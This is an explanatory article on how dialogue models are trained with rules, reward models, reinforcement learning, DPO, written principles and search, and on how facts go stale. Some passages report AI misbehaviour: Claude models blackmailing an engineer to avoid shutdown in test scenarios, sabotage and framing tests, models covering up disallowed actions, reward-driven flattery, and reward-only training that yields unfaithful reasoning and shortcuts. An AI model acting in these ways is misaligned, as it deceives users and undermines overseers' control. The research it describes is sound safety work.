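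Specific rules also seemed to make better classifiers. The researchers trained the rule model and a general safety classifier on the same conversations, then tested how well each detected whether any rule had been broken. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen rule-breaking conversation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that broke no rule, so guessing scores 0.5.

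| Training data | Rule model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 377 conversations) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This matters when collecting more data exposes more people to abuse. However, the rule model answered a question in words, while the general classifier used a separate output layer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the rules. The test set was also small, with about 160 conversations.

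### Choosing among eight drafts

For each turn, Sparrow writes eight drafts, four of them using search results. A program scores each draft and sends the best:

score = [e^p ÷ (e^p + e^a)] × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the draft's preference score, a is the average preference score on a set of test replies, and each q is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the n rules. The first part is the chance that a rater would prefer the draft to an average reply. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which falls further than an ordinary average when one probability is very low.

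Even so, a draft that breaks a rule can rank first. Suppose draft A has a preference score one point above average and a 99% chance of following each of the 23 rules. Draft B, with a score two points above average, ranks higher despite having only a 5% chance of following one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the other 22.

- A scores 0.73 × 0.99 = 0.72.
- B scores 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.77.

The program would send B, even though B almost certainly breaks a rule, because the 23rd root reduces the effect of a single low score. B would lose only if its chance of following that rule fell below about 1.4%. LaMDA's program would have removed a draft with such a low safety score before comparing quality.

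### Reinforcement learning

Writing and scoring eight drafts takes a lot of computation for every reply. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model is in use. Developers can combine the two methods. Glaese and colleagues first fine-tuned Chinchilla to imitate replies that raters had preferred and that broke no rule. They then trained this version by reinforcement learning, one message at a time.

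Each step begins with an unfinished conversation from one of four sources:

- questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations;
- conversations between raters and earlier models, cut off at a random point;
- hostile questions written by Chinchilla, using a template that asks for, say, "medical" or "legal" questions;
- conversations that Sparrow has produced during training.

The last source is a form of self-play. Sparrow writes the next message as either the assistant or the user, and if the message is well formed and scores highly enough, the program stores the longer conversation for a later training step. These conversations can grow to 12 messages and include follow-up questions that no rater wrote.

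When Sparrow writes as the assistant, its reward is, in outline,

reward = preference scores + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting.

The preference and rule models produce scores on different scales, so the program standardises the scores before adding them. When Sparrow writes as the user, the program uses only one of the preference scores, and it omits the rule scores because the rules do not apply to users.

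Another part of the network predicts the reward as Sparrow writes a reply. If the finished reply gets a higher reward than predicted, training makes its words more likely in that context, and if the reward is lower, training makes them less likely.

A reward model is only an approximation of raters' judgement, and a model trained hard against it may settle on a single high-scoring reply. To prevent this, Glaese and colleagues penalised Sparrow for moving away from the model it started as. Training maximises

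average reward − β × average of ln(current probability of the reply ÷ starting probability of the reply),

with β set to 0.2. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model favours replies that it would once have seldom written.

### How often Sparrow still broke the rules

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that the original prompted model broke rules "roughly 3x more often", which would be about 24%. The test covered 18 of the rules, leaving out those on general harm and helpfulness. Each conversation targeted only one rule, so the 8% does not count any other rules Sparrow may have broken.

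Reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning both reduced rule-breaking. Raters liked every version of the model better when its reply was chosen from several drafts. Sparrow broke the rules least often and was most popular with raters when it combined this selection with reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, the models that broke the fewest rules had trained on hostile conversations as well as on the rule scores.

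The training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters. Sparrow could often find a web page that supported medical advice or even a stereotype, which made a bad answer more convincing. And many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them. If so, their choices trained Sparrow to give replies that another part of its reward penalised.

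### Biases that no single reply reveals

A rule against stereotypes can stop a model from writing that women make bad scientists. It can't stop the model from rarely mentioning women when people ask about notable scientists, because each of those replies is acceptable by itself. Glaese and colleagues therefore tested for bias across many answers, using the score

bias = 2 × (answers that fit a stereotype ÷ answers that either fit or contradict one) − 1.

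The Winogender test measures gender bias by asking whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car." The answer is the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the customer. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased model scores 0. Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's score from 0.06 to 0.10, so the trained model was right 10 percentage points more often when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. On the harder half of a similar test, Winobias, the gap was about 36 points both before and after reinforcement learning.

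Some questions in the BBQ test cannot be answered from the text, so the right response is "I don't know". The score for these questions is the bias multiplied by the share that the model answers anyway. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, including age, disability and physical appearance.

Most of this increase seems to come from guessing. The prompted model correctly answered "I don't know" 87% of the time and Sparrow only 65%, so the share of wrong answers rose from 13% to 35%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives roughly 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. This suggests that Sparrow's guesses were no more stereotyped than the prompted model's, but that it made almost three times as many. Sparrow may guess more because raters prefer an answer to "I don't know". The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers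 had to show the models five worked examples before each BBQ question. Without the examples, the prompted model declined to answer any of the questions.

### When approval rewards flattery

A preference model predicts which reply people will choose, and people may choose a reply because it agrees with them or compliments them. Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for such replies into a strong habit, as a small calculation shows.

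Suppose that raters compare two versions of a reply that differ only in an opening compliment, and that they choose the flattering version 55% of the time. A preference model that fits these choices will score it higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. When training maximises average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

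starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

If the starting model included the compliment half the time, the ideal trained model would include it 73% of the time with β at 0.2, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05. With the weaker penalty, the model would flatter nearly everyone even though the raters are almost indifferent to the compliment.

Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran it, and withdrew the update within days. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, describes how the chatbot began to flatter people extravagantly, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. OpenAI later attributed the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and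 thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened other rewards that kept flattery in check.

Written rules help only with faults that someone has thought to write down. None of Sparrow's 23 rules mentions flattery or undue agreement. The closest are the rules against building a relationship with the user and making obviously false statements. A model could praise a mediocre business plan without clearly breaking either.

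### Preferences without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best possible model in the last example. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × ln(trained probability ÷ starting probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every reply to a given message, so it disappears when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the softmax for two replies gives

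P(rater picks the preferred reply) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (w − l))),

where w is ln(trained probability ÷ starting probability) for the reply that the rater preferred, and l is the same quantity for the rejected one. DPO adjusts the model directly to make this probability as high as possible over all the raters' choices. The language model thus takes over the job of the reward model.

At the start of training, the trained and starting probabilities are equal, so the formula gives 50%. If, after some training, the preferred reply is four times as likely as it was, the rejected reply is half as likely, and β is 0.5, the formula gives 74%. Further training widens the gap between the two replies, and a larger β lets the model fit the raters' choices with less change from where it started.

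DPO is simpler than Sparrow's training and takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to write new replies and no second model has to score them. But DPO trains only on pairs already collected, whereas Sparrow was trained on scores for replies it wrote during training. DPO does not remove flattery by itself. If raters preferred the flattering reply in a pair, training makes that reply more likely, as reinforcement learning would.

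### Principles that the model reads

Sparrow learned its rules indirectly, by imitating replies that raters judged to follow them and by training on the scores that reward models gave its messages. Other developers have since trained models on the written principles themselves, or used models to apply those principles.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A model first writes a reply to a harmful request, criticises the reply using a written principle, and revises it. Fine-tuning on the revisions gives a safer model. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements of harmlessness in training the preference model, while people still judge helpfulness.

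*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current document, is much more ambitious than a list of rules for raters. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic treats it as the final authority, so all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

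OpenAI's deliberative alignment, announced in 2024, applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training has three steps:

1. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, keeps only the good examples.
2. Fine-tuning uses these examples with the policy removed from the request, so the model has to learn the policy's content and bring it up unprompted.
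3. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a judge model that can read the policy.

A model trained with Sparrow's method can only infer the reason for a rule from approved replies and thousands of scores, and it may not infer one at all. Here the training examples state the reason, which might help the model in situations that the examples do not cover.

### How far the training carries over

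Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on a serious failure. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it was ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted alone and could use tools such as email.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

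| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI in similar dilemmas, acting well | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. To produce the examples with more reasoning, the researchers told the model to do things like be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed these extra instructions before training. OpenAI's method removes the safety policy in much the same way.

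The advice examples worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas, though they contained about 1/28 as much text. They also looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Their quality depended mostly on one step, where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

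Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted the test scenarios. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers.

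A model can score well on a test even if its training fixed the problem only in situations like those tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Developers who train on something close to their own test may therefore lose the ability to detect a problem they haven't solved.

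All of these experiments were run at Anthropic, mostly on its small and medium-sized models, and the tests covered a limited set of failures. The researchers do not fully understand why the documents work so well. They also found that models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so training on a description of Claude had not fully led the models to apply it to themselves.

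Evidence from the rest of 2026 is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including flattery, deception and compliance with attempts to get around safety training. The best methods reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to simulated multi-turn conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

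Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible. Chen and colleagues worked on one failure at a time, each with existing public tests, whereas Lindsey is concerned with a model's whole character, including its behaviour in situations nobody has yet written a test for.

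## How does a dialogue model learn to look things up?

Rules and rewards can discourage a model from making things up, but they can't supply facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training. Developers therefore train models to search as well. LaMDA drafts a reply, searches, and then rewrites the draft to fit what it finds.

### LaMDA's research loop

LaMDA can use a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system, which returns short facts or snippets of web pages with their URLs. A program sends each query to all three tools, and any tool that can't interpret the query returns nothing. For example, the calculator returns nothing for a question about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age.

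1. The model drafts a reply from the conversation alone, such as "He is 31 years old right now."
2. It reads the conversation and the draft, then writes a line that begins with the name of a recipient. If the recipient is the toolset, the program sends the rest of the line, here "Rafael Nadal's age", as a query.
3. The toolset returns a snippet that gives his age as 35, and the program adds this to the text that the model reads.
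4. The model writes another line. This can be a new query or a corrected reply to the user, "He is 35 years old right now."

The last two steps repeat until the model addresses the user. The program limits the number of queries so the loop cannot run forever.

Thoppilan and colleagues give an example in which LaMDA could send up to four queries. One of the researchers asked it what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. Its draft reply praised her later work and said she had inspired the painter Miró. This is hard to believe, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model then sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" twice. The first snippet described her late start as an artist. The second, from the same web page, mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The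 final reply left out Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement and linked to the page.

The model dropped the claim about Miró because it found no support for it, although neither snippet contradicted it. Groundedness requires this, but the same behavior would also remove a true claim that a search failed to confirm. The rewrite also lost the draft's opinion of the sculptures, even though the user had asked for one.

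### Raters as researchers

LaMDA learned this routine by imitating raters. They worked through 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns, either talking to LaMDA themselves or reading earlier conversations one turn at a time. A rater decided whether each statement contained a claim that might need a source. Common sense and claims about LaMDA's improvised persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week", did not need one. The rater researched any other claim with the same tools LaMDA would use, rewrote the statement to fit the results, and cited any web pages used.

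Each correction provided two kinds of training example. The draft and the rater's query taught LaMDA what to search for, and the snippet and the rewritten statement taught it how to use the result. Raters also marked the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect in another 9,000 turns, and these labels helped it rank its candidates.

LaMDA scored 73.2% for groundedness on a test of 784 conversation turns. Training on the quality and safety labels alone gave 67.9%, so learning to search added only about 5 points. Citation accuracy, which doesn't test whether the linked page supports the reply, was 65%. LaMDA gave well-sourced information more often than people without search tools, but far less often than people with them. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that progress was limited to simple questions of fact, and that LaMDA could still misreport a source.

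### What other systems rewarded

Other developers tried different designs at about the same time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. DeepMind's GopherCite quotes its evidence. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022), from Facebook AI Research, introduced SeeKeR, which copies useful sentences from web pages before it replies. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extended that design for a public chatbot. Sparrow uses reward models to choose between replies with and without evidence.

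| System | What raters saw | What training rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | A draft reply and search results | Matching the raters' queries and corrections |
| WebGPT | Two answers, each with quoted references | Matching people's browsing, then writing answers that raters would prefer |
| GopherCite | Two answers, each with a quotation | Writing answers that raters would prefer and would judge plausible and supported |
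| SeeKeR | In tests, replies without the retrieved text | Matching people's queries, chosen sentences and replies |
| BlenderBot 3 | Replies, and the search steps behind bad ones | Matching people's examples and their corrections to each step |
| Sparrow | Four replies, two of them with evidence | Writing replies that raters would prefer and that followed the rules |

#### WebGPT

WebGPT searches Bing, follows links, scrolls and saves quotations by writing commands. At each step it sees only a summary of where it is and what it has done. When it stops browsing, after at most 100 actions, it writes an answer from the question and the saved quotations. It learned the commands from about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train and test a reward model.

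The best version researched and wrote 64 answers to each question, then gave the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers by the people it had learned from. They preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, even after the researchers removed the references.

Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Raters preferred the picked answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained further by reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the reward model can score what each attempt found.

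Raters could check an answer against its references without doing their own research. But judging answers this way also rewards a model for quoting whatever a rater will find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

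#### GopherCite

In GopherCite, a program sends the user's question straight to Google, so the model does not choose its own queries. The model reads long extracts from the results, then writes an answer followed by a quotation. As the model writes the quotation, the program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the model cannot make up a quotation.

To get the first training examples, Menick and colleagues showed a few sample answers to a language model not yet trained for the task and had it write tens of thousands more. Raters picked out the good ones, which gave a training set of about 5,000. The finished system's answers were plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions from the Natural Questions set and 67% of requests for explanations from ELI5. The system could also decline to answer when its best draft had a low reward score. When it declined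 the lowest-scoring third of questions, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

The model writes its answer before the quotation, so it can produce an answer first and then select a passage to support it. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer. Raters can judge whether the quotation matches the answer, but they can't see which text the answer depended on.

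#### SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3

SeeKeR uses the same model three times for each reply. The model first writes a search query, then copies the most relevant text from up to five web pages, and finally writes a reply based on that text. An earlier chatbot, BlenderBot 2, wrote its reply directly from several documents and sometimes mixed up their facts or ignored them. To teach the model to write search queries, Shuster and colleagues trained it on 42,306 queries that people had written during conversations.

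Raters held 100 conversations with each chatbot. They judged 46% of SeeKeR's replies knowledgeable, compared with 28% for BlenderBot 2, and also found SeeKeR's replies more engaging. They marked similar shares as factually incorrect, 3.9% for SeeKeR and 4.2% for BlenderBot 2. Glaese and colleagues point out that these raters did not see the retrieved text, so they may have missed errors that the source would have revealed.

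BlenderBot 3 adds a long-term memory and a step that decides whether to search. The developers took examples for this step from conversations in which people either had or had not used outside information. They also studied which kind of correction helps most. When a reply was bad, raters identified whether the search query, the search results or the reply was at fault, and suggested something better.

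| Training of a 3-billion-parameter SeeKeR | Good replies |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 49.3% |
| Corrected final replies | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step at fault | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step at fault, plus good/bad ratings | 59.1% |

A corrected reply shows the model what it should have written, but not that a poor search query caused the error. Shuster and colleagues collected this feedback on small models and found that it also improved the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3.

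### How Sparrow chooses whether to cite

Sparrow's raters first read the conversation and said whether the next reply should use the internet. They then saw four possible replies, two of which came with an extract from a web page. They judged whether each reply was plausible and whether its extract, if it had one, supported it. For replies without an extract, they judged whether facts from the internet could support them. Finally, they picked the best of the four. This choice trained the reward model on the quality of the reply and the search query, and on whether to show evidence at all.

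Sparrow writes eight drafts for each turn. Four of them use search results, which come from two queries, with up to two results from each. Sparrow cites a source when one of these four drafts gets the highest score.

Choosing among several drafts accounts for much of the best version's 78% score for supported and plausible replies.

| Version | Replies supported and plausible, when evidence was given |
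|---|---|
| Prompted model that always searches | 61% |
| Fine-tuned model, one reply | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of eight | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of two | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of eight | 78% |

With eight drafts, reinforcement learning improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only two points, which is within the margin of error.

In about 90% of 631 test turns, Sparrow's choice of whether to give evidence matched the raters' view of whether it was needed. The test included casual questions, where the right choice is usually obvious. In 7% of all turns, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but in about half of these the raters changed their minds after reading the reply. In others, Sparrow had rightly declined a medical question, the search had returned no good results, or the rater had made a mistake.

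Some of the researchers fact-checked 100 of Sparrow's conversations and 100 with the prompted model without search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, compared with 63% of the prompted model's. The shares rated simply "true" were 63% and 44%. These results are encouraging but preliminary. The researchers were grading their own system on questions not designed to trick it, and Sparrow had both search and extra training, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

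Sparrow uses only one extract per reply, so it cannot combine several sources. Glaese and colleagues also did not study whether the sources were trustworthy.

### Learning to search from the final answer

All these systems needed people to demonstrate searches or judge the results. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that good demonstrations are hard to collect in large numbers. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning with a much simpler reward to train models to search.

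Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, gave a model questions with known short answers. The model reasons in writing and, when it needs information, writes a query between two markers. A program pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues reasoning. It can search again or give its final answer, up to a fixed number of actions. The reward is

1 if the final answer exactly matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise.

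The model learns when to search and what to search for without being shown examples. If a query tends to lead to the right answer, training makes similar queries more likely. Training adjusts the model only on the words it wrote, because including the search engine's text would mean that a correct answer also trained the model to produce the retrieved passages.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave the exact answer 43.1% of the time on average across seven sets of questions. The same model scored 30.4% when a program ran a single search before it answered, and 27.6% after similar reinforcement learning without search. The search engine covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which is much tidier than the web. *ReSearch* (2025) reports a similar method that also needs no examples of reasoning to imitate.

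### Right answers without the evidence

WebGPT's and Sparrow's raters looked at the evidence, but Search-R1's reward depends only on the answer. If a model searches for a composer's birthplace, finds an irrelevant page and answers correctly from memory, it gets the full reward, while a model that faithfully reports what a mistaken page states gets nothing. The reward therefore encourages factual answers but does not directly encourage faithful ones.

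Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured the problem by checking three links in the model's written work:

- whether each query follows from the reasoning before it;
- whether the reasoning after a search uses the results properly;
- whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the second link, and for the third they checked whether the answer appeared in the reasoning. The table shows their results on Natural Questions for Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA.

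| Model (7 billion parameters) | Exact answers | Reasoning uses results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1, with a reward for correct format | 48.8% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| ReSearch | 39.6% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| DeSA | 46.8% | 25.5% | 57.5% |

The second version of Search-R1 got slightly more answers right, but its reasoning used the search results only about a third as often, a change that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Zhou and colleagues read some of its outputs and found that it often issued a new query without discussing the results of the last one. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

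Their remedy, VERITAS, adds small rewards for faithfulness:

reward = exact answer + 0.05 × reasoning uses results + 0.02 × answer appears in reasoning.

Using a large model to judge every step would be too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller one on 24,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements. Its judgements matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. The researchers phased in the new rewards only after the model learning to search had seen all the training questions once. Across all seven sets of questions, the use of search results rose from 60.8% to 69.3%, the share of answers that appeared in the reasoning rose from 80.8% to 87.0%, and exact answers rose from 43.1% to 44.5%.

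The timing mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested it with only the reward for using search results.

| Training | Exact answers | Reasoning uses results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| New reward phased in | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| New reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

When the reward applied from the start of training, the model became more faithful but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues think the model learned to satisfy the judge before it had explored enough ways to find answers.

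They also conclude that better faithfulness leads to better accuracy, but the evidence is weaker. On the 2Wiki question set, exact answers rose from 38.1% to 41.9%, while the use of search results barely changed, from 34.9% to 35.6%. The small judge that supplied the reward also measured the use of results, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's mistakes. Even if the written reasoning matches the evidence, the model may have reached its answer in another way, a limitation that Menick and colleagues had acknowledged in GopherCite.

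### Paying for evidence as well as answers

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) made citations part of the reward. The models were trained on questions that require several linked facts, such as identifying an unnamed person through an unnamed employer. A language model first splits each question into statements, which serve as a checklist. A statement counts only if the final response names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the final answer through other supported statements. The last condition stops a model from earning credit for well-sourced but irrelevant facts. The checker also reads at most 20 cited pages, so the model can't succeed by citing everything.

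For each question, the model makes several attempts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a correct answer is

0.7 + 0.3 × (share of the checklist satisfied ÷ highest share in the group),

while a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose that two attempts are correct, and that one satisfies four of five statements, the most in the group, while the other satisfies two. They earn 1 and 0.85. With a reward for the answer alone, both would earn 1, and training would favour them equally. A well-cited wrong answer still earns nothing, so the model can't trade accuracy for citations.

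The researchers tested a 30-billion-parameter model on four sets of hard search questions, including BrowseComp, which covers information that is difficult to find on the web. Each figure below is the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when it could use up to 128,000 tokens of text, twice the limit during reinforcement learning.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
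|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| + reward for the answer alone | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| + reward for answer and evidence | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model worse on two of the four tests. With the 64,000-token limit used in training, the same reward had improved it on all four. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the model had learned shortcuts, such as checking only some of the clues in a question. Shortcuts save space under a tight limit, but a model that relies on them benefits less from a higher limit. The evidence reward led to more thorough checking, which benefits from the extra space.

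The checklist is easy to write because the training questions are artificial and built from linked facts. A user's question rarely comes with such a list. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to open-ended research tasks, but in ordinary conversation the method would need another way to decide which claims an answer should support.

Models can also search too much. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for relying on retrieved text can encourage unnecessary searches, while rewarding it for searching only when necessary doesn't show whether it used what it found. Its method rewards both behaviors together. In tests on four sets of questions, the trained models had competitive accuracy and searched less than other search models, and their answers depended more on the evidence. *SOAR* (2026) requires the model to declare which source its evidence came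 from and rewards it when the declaration matches the evidence.

A model can also respond to an unclear question by asking what the user means. This helps only if the available documents can answer the clarified question. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization to teach a model to ask about options that the retrieved passages cover. The rejected questions were made automatically by mixing the outputs of two models, one that saw the passages and one that didn't, which produced fluent questions with unsupported details. On one set of search requests, this training raised an automatic faithfulness score from 79.1 with fine-tuning alone to 81.7.

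Several citations may amount to one piece of evidence if the cited pages all copied the same report. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains reward models to judge the question, retrieved pages, answer and citations together, including whether the evidence comes from independent sources. Sparrow's raters could not have judged independence because they saw only one extract beside each reply.

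## Does retrieval keep a dialogue model up to date?

A dialogue model that doesn't search can only answer from what its parameters retain from training. For example, the UK government changes the full new state pension every April, and in April 2026 it rose from £230.25 to £241.30 a week. A model trained on text up to mid-2025 may have seen £230.25 many times as the current rate. When asked for the rate, it will probably keep giving that figure unless developers retrain it or a search corrects it.

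### How models age

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with pairs of language models. They trained one model in each pair only on text from up to September 2017, and the other on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on 1,000 other documents from each month of those two years and compared their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

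| Text | Perplexity, older training text | Perplexity, newer training text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 22.45 | 21.11 | 6% |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 21.33 | 18.38 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 23.07 | 21.38 | 8% |

The gap depends partly on how much recent text the second model was trained on. In the larger news collection, 35% of the model's training documents came from the test period, compared with 6% in the smaller one.

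The older models got steadily worse as the test documents moved further from their training period. Their predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest, and their performance fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. The pension rate is a number that politicians set, so an older model is likely to get it wrong. Larger models deteriorated in the same way, and a smaller model trained on newer text could outperform a model 60% larger that had not seen that text.

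These models had only 287 million parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But making a model larger cannot give it a figure first published after its training ended. In November 2025 the chatbot Grok repeatedly claimed that Mark Carney "has never been Prime Minister" of Canada, according to rdnewsnow's *X's AI chatbot claims Carney isn't PM, Russian video set in Toronto* (2025). Carney had taken office that March. A model relying on text from before then would make this mistake, although Grok's error could have had other causes.

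### Three remedies

Developers can train the model again on newer text, fine-tune it on the facts that have changed, or let it look them up.

| Remedy | Main cost | How the pension answer can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A large amount of computation for every update | The rate changes again before the next training |
| Fine-tuning on new facts | Someone must find each changed fact and write examples | The model learns the figure slowly and may lose other facts |
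| Retrieval | A search, and more text to read, for each question | The search returns an old page, or the model ignores a current one |

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a form of retraining that needs less computation, in which the model keeps adjusting its parameters slightly as it processes new documents. This lowered perplexity on the smaller news collection only slightly, from 22.45 to 22.17. Perplexity fell much more, from 110 to 66, on 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England.

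Having the word earlier in the text the model could read helped even more. When one of these words first appeared in a document, the model without updates had a perplexity of 695. When the word appeared again, perplexity was 76 if the first appearance was still within the text the model could read, and 2,719 if it was not. Words that recur only after a long gap may be harder to predict anyway, so the last two figures are not a perfect comparison. Still, they suggest that retrieval works because a model can copy an unfamiliar name or number from the text it is given.

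### Teaching facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on new facts seems an attractive middle course because developers already fine-tune their models for other reasons. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the facts a model already has.

They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model with no instruction training, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out which answers the model knew, they asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, then sorted the questions into four groups.

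| Group | What the model answered before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most probable answer was right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most probable answer was right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples were right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was right | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of facts it didn't already know. They then tested it without retrieval on questions about other facts, so the score measured how well it could still use its original knowledge. They treated a drop in the score as a sign of more hallucination.

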